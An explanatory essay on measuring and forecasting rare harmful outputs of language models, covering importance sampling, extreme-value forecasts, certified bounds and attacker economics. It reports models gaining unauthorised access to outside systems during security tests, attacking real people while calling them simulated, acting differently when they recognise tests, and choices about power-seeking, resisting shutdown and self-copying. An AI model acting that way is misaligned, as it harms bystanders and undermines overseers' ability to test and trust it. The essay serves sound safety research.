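Twenty tries will usually miss an answer that comes up once in 1,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five open models each answer 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times per request. The requests were plainly worded, with no attempt to trick the model, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table also shows the results when each model gave a single answer, always choosing its most likely next word.

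| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the single answers revealed about 5 failing requests and the repeated sampling about 232.

### How many prompts can fail?

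A prompt with elicitation probability *Q* has a 1 − (1 − *Q*)ᴷ chance of producing at least one bad answer in *K* samples. If *Q* is one in 10,000, that chance is 1% with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000 and over 99.99% with 100,000. So the number of prompts that have failed after *K* samples is roughly the number with an elicitation probability above 1/*K*. Ordinary sampling gives almost every possible output some chance, so with enough samples every model would fail on all 313 prompts.

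A count of prompts that can fail needs a stated threshold, such as an elicitation probability above one in 10,000, because otherwise a tester could raise the count just by sampling for longer. By the rule of three, 30,000 answers without a failure give 95% confidence that a prompt is below this threshold. Doing this for all 313 requests would take about 9.4 million answers per model.

The threshold can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests with more samples. Llama seems to fail often on fewer requests than Qwen and occasionally on more. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that model rankings change when testers sample many answers.

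A model with more failing prompts can still give fewer harmful answers, as model B does with its 3,000 rare flaws. Testers need the elicitation probabilities to predict the number of harmful answers.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. They altered each model to refuse less often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer to correct for the change.

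Let *m(y)* be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *a(y)* the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h(y)* be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by *a(y)* doesn't change it:

$$Q = \sum_y m(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y a(y)\,\frac{m(y)}{a(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each harmful answer counts as *m(y)/a(y)* instead of 1. With *n* samples from the altered model, the estimate is therefore

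$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m(y_i)}{a(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

It is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer 1 | 8 in 100,000 | 20% | 1/2,500 |
| Harmful answer 2 | 2 in 100,000 | 30% | 1/15,000 |
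| Refusal | all the rest | 50% | not counted |

In 1,000 samples, the altered model gives the first harmful answer about 200 times and the second about 300 times. The weights add up to 200/2,500 + 300/15,000 = 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 10,000, which is the correct total. With 1,000 samples from the original model, testers would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. If *r* is the share of the altered model's answers that are harmful, the variance is

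$$\frac{Q^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

The first part is large if the altered model rarely gives a harmful answer. In the second, *D* measures how much the mix of harmful answers differs between the two models, and is zero if the mix is the same. In the example, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.67, so the brackets contain 1 + 1.33. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 4.3 million answers to reach the same standard error.

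The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely gives the original model's most likely harmful answer. Suppose the altered model gives that answer in only 0.1% of samples and a second harmful answer in 49.9%. In 90% of tests with 100 samples, the first answer never appears. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, which is five times too low, and the problem can't be detected from the sample. In most of the other tests, the first answer appears once and makes the estimate about eight times too high. The estimates still average out to the correct value over many tests, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

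This is harder with real answers because they are long, and an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If each word of a 100-word answer is 10% less likely under the altered model, the answer's weight is nearly 38,000. Angell and colleagues therefore kept their altered models close to the originals, and chose the strength of the alteration with a trial on a tenth of the requests.

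With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 samples for probabilities around one in 10,000. The reduction was much larger in the two-answer example, where the weights were far more even than they are for real text. They also tried the method on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling in every comparison, and its advantage was larger when bad answers were rarer.

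Testers need access to the model's parameters to alter it in this way, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They explain that it can be extended to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn and simulating the user's replies. Longer conversations would probably make the weights more uneven, because there would be more ratios to multiply.

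### The same request in other words

Estimates that take less computation let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Grok-3 refused to rewrite the other four. The new versions generally meant the same as the originals, but many had elicitation probabilities that were several orders of magnitude higher or lower.

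Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer 300-million-fold, from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. For the same request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose 10,000-fold, from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from zero to 14%.

These comparisons use the worst of 25 rewrites, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical change in wording. The worst rewrite might also rank worst partly because of estimation error. To check, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewrite. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The high estimates therefore reflected real differences between wordings.

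The elicitation probability of one wording can differ greatly from the average risk of the request. Suppose users word a request in 25 equally common ways, and the model gives a harmful answer 14% of the time to one wording and almost never to the others. The average risk is 14%/25, or about 0.6%. A tester who tries one wording at random has a 96% chance of picking one that almost never fails, and would then miss nearly all the risk even with a perfect estimate for that wording.

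### Estimates too small to check

The smallest of these estimates are far below what Angell and colleagues could verify. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so the lowest nonzero value was 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 5 in a trillion, they would have needed 200 billion samples to expect one harmful answer.

They excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples from the comparison, which removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. This also distorts the comparison for the rare failures that were observed. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look wrong. Even for a request with ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples,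 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

If a request produces no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. Any smaller figure is reliable only if the altered model covered all the likely ways the original could give a harmful answer. The estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B is almost certainly too low, and probably means only that the sample contained no harmful answers.

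### When the judge is wrong

Importance sampling estimates how often the judging model would call an answer harmful, so it reproduces the judge's mistakes. Larsen had two models judge the same answers, and they disagreed on about 11%. Some apparent changes in a model's behaviour were changes in the judge's verdict. Qwen 2.5's answers should barely vary at temperature zero, but 81 requests still got inconsistent labels, and judging errors alone explained at least 9 of them.

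False alarms matter more as the number of samples grows, because a single one is enough to count a prompt as failing. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests once each and found no harmful answers with any of three judging methods. When they sampled 100 answers per request, a check that looked only for the absence of standard refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while a judging model counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so they contained neither a refusal nor any harmful help.

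With 10,000 samples per request, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading counts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once on each request. Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on almost exactly that share of requests. Its failures may well be real, but the count alone doesn't rule out false alarms at this low rate.

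People can check for false alarms fairly easily, because they need to read only the flagged answers. Harmful answers that the judge missed make the estimate too low, and they are much harder to find among the millions that it passed.

### Tests on events with known probabilities

To test whether a method works for very rare outputs, researchers need outputs whose true probabilities they can calculate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used such outputs in a simpler setting, where the model always chose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They estimated how often a random prompt would make the model produce one particular token. This is a trigger rate for an artificial input distribution, whereas Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities for fixed prompts.

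Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and obtained the reference values from 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for prompts that produced the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach measured the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolated to how often the model would produce the token, without needing to find a prompt that produced it. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

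Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for a failing prompt can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambled results as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with a one in a billion chance could be split into nine steps that each have a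 one in ten chance. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who worries mainly about missing a danger might prefer that bias.

Yang and colleagues returned to fixed prompts and random answers. Most of their 319 test events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a short output. Testers can estimate the probability of such an event without waiting for the token to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every next token at each step. For each output, they add up the target token's probability at each step until the token first appears, then they average the totals over many outputs. Even for the rarest tokens, with probabilities near one in a billion, the resulting reference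 values had standard errors of about 1%.

Their method, *iterative unalignment*, trains a copy of the model for each event. Training raises the event's probability in the copy and penalises the copy for departing from the original's probabilities. The penalty increases if the weights in the latest batch of outputs are too uneven. After training, testers sample from the copy and weight its outputs as before. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, used one altered version of each model for all the harmful requests.

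In one test, Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, to write outputs of 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 outputs. Even including this training, the method used about 950 times less computing time than ordinary sampling.

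Rough estimates needed even fewer samples. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. That is enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in three million.

For more common events, the training can take more computing time than it saves. The method used more than twice as much computing time as ordinary sampling when the event was three given words appearing in a set order, which had a probability of about one in 10,000. For a similar event with a probability of about one in 800,000, it used 35 times less. The 950-fold saving is therefore not directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report for more common and much more realistic failures.

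*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which doesn't require training a copy of the model. It starts with one output, repeatedly cuts it off at some point and lets the model rewrite the rest, and favours rewrites that are closer to the rare event. The paper tests this on a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events with a slightly larger computing budget than they gave their own method, but it never produced an event with a probability below about one in 100,000.

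Iterative unalignment has not yet been tested on a realistic failure with a known probability. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were particular tokens or a high score from a simple profanity detector, so it was obvious what the copy should learn to do. Yang and colleagues also consider an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest training the copy to issue the delete command more often, then counting only the runs in which it also had the permissions it needed. Runs without those permissions would waste some samples. It would be worse if the agent could also destroy the data by a method that the training had ignored. The copy might then rarely use that method, and the estimate could be far too low without the weights showing a problem.

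## How are test measurements extended to millions of real queries?

Developers can predict the number of failures in use by multiplying the average failure probability in a test by the number of queries they expect. If that probability is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if one query in a million fails, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries and 63% in a day with a million queries.

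Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied this arithmetic to 90 risky prompts. With three answers per prompt, two small open models had nearly equal safety scores: 0.978 out of 1 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The expected number of failures per 100,000 queries depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

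| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and answers without a clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Repeated sampling, Broadwater's explanation for the contrast with the safety scores, can't be the whole cause, because more answers make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. On Broadwater's scoring scale, which gives half a point to a harmless answer without a clear refusal, Gemma's 9,000 answers would score about 0.88. Three answers per prompt should have given a similar score, so the two stages probably also differed in some other way, such as how they graded answers.

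The figures also apply only to queries like the 90 prompts. If one in 1,000 real queries resembled them and Gemma never failed on the rest, 100,000 real queries would produce about 20 failures instead of 19,504.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Multiplying a test's failure rate by the number of real queries gives no useful estimate if the test produced no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from such a test by using elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each query is to produce a given behavior. Even if every answer was safe, the highest of these probabilities give an idea of what a larger set of queries would contain.

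Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of *Q*(1,000), and the tenth highest is an estimate of *Q*(100). Jones and colleagues extrapolate from these to much larger *n*, and use the result to forecast three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The forecast is simply *Q(n)*.
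- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. If *Q*(1,000,000) is 50%, one query in a million is above 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of *n* queries once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulating queries from the measured and extrapolated probabilities.

Aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low, because many small chances add up.

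To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a billion has a score of about −3.0, one in 1,000 has a score of about −1.9, and one in two has a score of about 0.4. Any score, however high or low, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores can't produce a forecast outside that range.

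Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of random values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. If μ and β are the location and spread of that distribution, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is

$$1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

Each fixed increase in the score therefore makes higher scores rarer by the same factor. The scores of individual queries have the same kind of tail. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

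$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest test scores. By definition, a share 1/*n* of queries scores above ψₙ, the score that corresponds to *Q(n)*. Substituting 1/*n* for *S* gives

$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The paper prints log *n* − *b* in this formula, apparently by mistake, since the derivation in its appendix leads to a plus sign.

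Suppose a test puts *Q*(100) at one in a million and *Q*(1,000) at one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so ten times as many queries reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The straight line implies that every further tenfold increase reduces it by another third:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
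| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

If all queries follow this line, the average failure probability is about 1.3 in a million. A million queries would then have about a 73% chance of producing at least one failure. About 90% of the expected failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, which a test of 1,000 queries barely samples.

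The forecast is sensitive to those few test queries. If *Q*(1,000) were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in 60 to about one in 3,000. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any single query, but with 1,000 test queries the points cover only the range from *Q*(100) to *Q*(1,000).

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers then used a model's word probabilities to calculate, without sampling any answers, the probability that it would answer with one particular harmful sentence.

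One study used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

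Some forecasts were very far off. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 47. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. But the average error was less than two percentage points, so the largest relative errors were mostly among tiny probabilities. Larger tests reduced the average factor from about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

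The table gives the average error for each kind of forecast, again on a logarithmic scale. The last row comes from a separate experiment on harmful choices by the model itself.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |
| Behaviour frequency for misaligned choices | 11 | 12,500 |

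For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used thresholds from 10% to 90% and made forecasts only when fewer than one query in *m* was above the threshold, where *m* is the size of the test, so a typical test would contain at most one such query. They also replaced the probability of the whole sentence with the probability of its key word given the words before it, because whole sentences rarely had high probabilities. The second column therefore doesn't fairly show which quantity is easiest to forecast.

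In a more realistic experiment, researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained the key word. When every test query had less than a 50% chance of producing the key word but a later query had more than a 50% chance, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. A harmless answer can also contain the key word, so this is still only a rough measure of harm.

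This version of the method samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 test queries. That makes 100,000 answers, ten times as many as in the largest deployment in the experiment. The method saves work only if the real deployment produces far more than 100,000 answers, or if testers can measure elicitation probabilities with less computation, for example by importance sampling.

The experiment on misaligned choices tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as legal adviser. They combined these with 107 questions, each with one misaligned and one acceptable option. One question asked whether the model, when helping a government agency, would rather analyse its existing policies or create new ones.

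The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the bell curve's by 12. The average errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The two methods were about equally accurate when results from ten questions at a time were combined. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

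All these forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would require measuring elicitation probabilities for millions or billions of queries. In a related experiment on choosing between red-teaming models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this bias grew as the forecasts extended further.

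### A rare trigger the line can't predict

Jones and colleagues do not need a list of flaws because they use only each query's elicitation probability. But they assume, when they extend the straight line, that the riskiest real queries are more extreme versions of the riskiest test queries, and a flaw with an unusual trigger can break that pattern.

Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including the phrase. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores contain no sign of the phrase, and the forecast of the worst-query risk among 100,000 queries might be one in 60. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contains the phrase, which would make the true worst-query risk 100%.

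### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens if they don't. Burden, Cebrian and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write the risk of a model *M* in a way that shows what can change:

$$\text{Risk}(M) = \sum_{U,C,o} P(U)\,P(C \mid U,M)\,P(o \mid C,U,M)\,\text{Harm}(o)$$

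*U* is a user, *C* is a conversation and *o* is an output. The formula multiplies the chance of each combination by the harm it does, then adds the results.

New users change *P(U)*. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 medical queries and one in a million other queries. If 1% of queries in a trial are medical, the model fails about 11 times per million queries. If hospitals then adopt it and 30% of queries are medical, the same model fails about 300 times per million. Developers who measured the two rates separately could predict this increase by recalculating the average with the new share of medical queries, but they could not predict an increase caused by a kind of query that was missing from the trial.

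New tools can change both the chance of a bad action and the harm it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

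Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one incident per 47,000 transcripts. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of test and from training, found four incidents of that severity, or about one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the transcripts in the later scan came from other settings. Neither rate is a sensible forecast for customers who give a model internet access for ordinary office work.

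A model update changes the elicitation probabilities. In Sheng and Lu's experiments, every update broke some previously correct answers. Developers can send stored queries to the new model and fit the line again. This is harder with stored conversations, because the user's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer. People may also ask an improved model for things they never asked the old one, which would also change *P(C | U,M)*.

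Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or a small trial, then updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This would help more if use changes gradually than if attackers adapt to the model or a new product suddenly brings in a different group of users.

### Models that recognise tests

Even if testers copy real queries exactly, other details may reveal to a model that it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

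This doesn't mean the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this influence changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Correcting a forecast would require both estimates.

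Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never fails those, but fails one time in 1,000 when it does not think it is being tested. Testers would measure a failure rate of 4 in 100,000. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in deployment would be one in 1,000, or 25 times higher. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

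Tests can also overestimate how often a model will fail, if it behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

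It is difficult to tell real improvement from awareness of being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test. Improvement from training should carry over to real use, but if awareness explains the better behavior, some of the improvement may disappear after release.

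Developers could check a forecast against failures in real use, if they can detect those failures. Detection may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour by AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Certified limits for whole conversations

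A model may refuse a harmful question asked alone but answer it in the middle of a conversation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate limits on the probability that a whole conversation produces a catastrophic response, such as instructions for making a toxin. They call these limits certified because the limits hold with 95% confidence for a precisely defined distribution of conversations.

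Wang and colleagues started with 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions that were related to it but less openly harmful, and the researchers kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings to form a network, then generated conversations in four ways:

- choosing questions at random, sometimes with a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) in front
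- following links from one question to the next
- following links, but ending on a question close to the harmful goal
- following links adaptively, tending to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

They ran 50 conversations for each goal and method, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. They then used the number of catastrophic conversations to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities, for the true probability of a catastrophic conversation. The table shows the median limits across the 40 cybercrime goals for two of the methods.

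| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Claude's limits were higher with linked questions than with random ones, while the opposite was true for DeepSeek. A certificate for one distribution therefore doesn't apply to another, even when both use the same 100 questions.

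With 50 conversations, the intervals are wide. Even if none of the conversations contains a catastrophic response, the upper limit is 7.1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a catastrophic response. The test can show that DeepSeek-R1 is much riskier than Nova Premier in these conversations, but not that Nova Premier is safe enough for millions of users.

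The certificates cover a huge number of conversations, since there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order five different questions from a list of 100. But real users don't pick from such a list with equal probability, and most have no harmful goal. Other certificates cover far less. One in *Lumos* (2025) applies to three-turn conversations drawn from a handmade network of seven questions, which allows at most 343 different sequences. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous limits for a single fixed prompt, so using them to predict failures in deployment would also require information about which prompts people send.

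Multiplying the lower limits on each turn's probability of being safe gives a lower limit for the whole conversation, but this limit weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. If each turn is at least 99% likely to be safe whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that all turns are safe is only about 82% for 20 turns and 37% for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter limits by grouping similar points in a conversation and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn.

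Wang and colleagues avoid the multiplication by treating each conversation as one trial, however many turns it has. Developers could do the same with a random sample of real conversations with the current model. The limit would then apply to real use for as long as the model and its users stayed the same.

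## What changes when attackers choose the inputs?

A flaw that ordinary users almost never trigger can cause failures every day once an attacker knows about it. Suppose ordinary users trigger a flaw once in a billion queries. A service that answers a million queries a day would then fail about once every three years. An attacker who finds the flaw can cause 1,000 failures a day by sending the same query 1,000 times.

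The trigger rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from attackers. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) points out that reliability estimates assume testers and users send similar inputs, but many vulnerabilities appear only when someone deliberately enters abnormal data. The more useful quantity is *f*, the chance that an attacker with a given budget discovers the flaw.

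### One easy flaw or a hundred hard ones

If the attacker's chances of finding each flaw are independent, the chance of a break (finding at least one flaw) is

$$1-\prod_i (1-f_i)$$

One flaw with *f* = 0.63 gives a 63% chance of a break. So do 100 flaws with *f* = 0.01 each, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is also about 63%. Fixing the single flaw removes the risk, but fixing one of the hundred lowers it only from 63.4% to 63.0%, and fixing fifty still leaves about 39%.

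Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites an argument by Anderson that having many hard-to-find vulnerabilities favours the attacker, who needs to find only one, while the defender needs to find them all. The table shows the attacker's chance of a break after developers have searched for flaws and fixed everything they found. A search with ten times the attacker's budget counts as ten independent searches.

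| Developers' budget compared with the attacker's | One flaw, *f* = 0.63 | 100 flaws, *f* = 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 63% | 63% |
| Equal | 23% | 63% |
| 10 times | 0.003% | 60% |
| 100 times | practically 0 | 31% |
| 500 times | practically 0 | 0.7% |

The formula gives the wrong answer if some attackers can find every flaw and others can find none. Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a technique that exposes all 100 flaws, and the rest know nothing useful. A randomly chosen attacker still has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw, but now has only a 1% chance of breaking the model, and fixing 99 of the flaws would not reduce that chance. If 100 randomly chosen attackers try independently, there is again a 63% chance that at least one knows the technique.

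### What publication does

If someone posts one of the hundred flaws online, anyone who reads the post no longer has to search for it, so their chance of discovering it rises from 1% to nearly 100% and stays there until developers fix it.

Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues in which attacks on a vulnerability were fairly rare while only a description was available, and rose dramatically once someone released a tool for exploiting it. A fix usually comes out with the description, but many people install it late, so a substantial number of machines can remain vulnerable for months.

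This led Rescorla to ask in 2004 whether someone who finds a vulnerability should report it at all. Let *C*ₚᵤᵦ be the harm from attacks after publication, *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the harm from secret attacks before it, and *p* the chance that attackers would find the vulnerability on their own. Reporting it leads to publication and costs *C*ₚᵤᵦ. Staying silent costs nothing unless attackers find it, in which case it costs both amounts, because somebody will eventually notice the attacks and publish. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

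$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, *p* has to be above 50%.

If a language model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can update it for every user at once and publish the flaw afterwards. *C*ₚᵤᵦ may then be close to zero, in which case reporting is clearly better. If people have downloaded the model, they can keep using the old version indefinitely, and publishing the flaw helps anyone who wants to attack that version.

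### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

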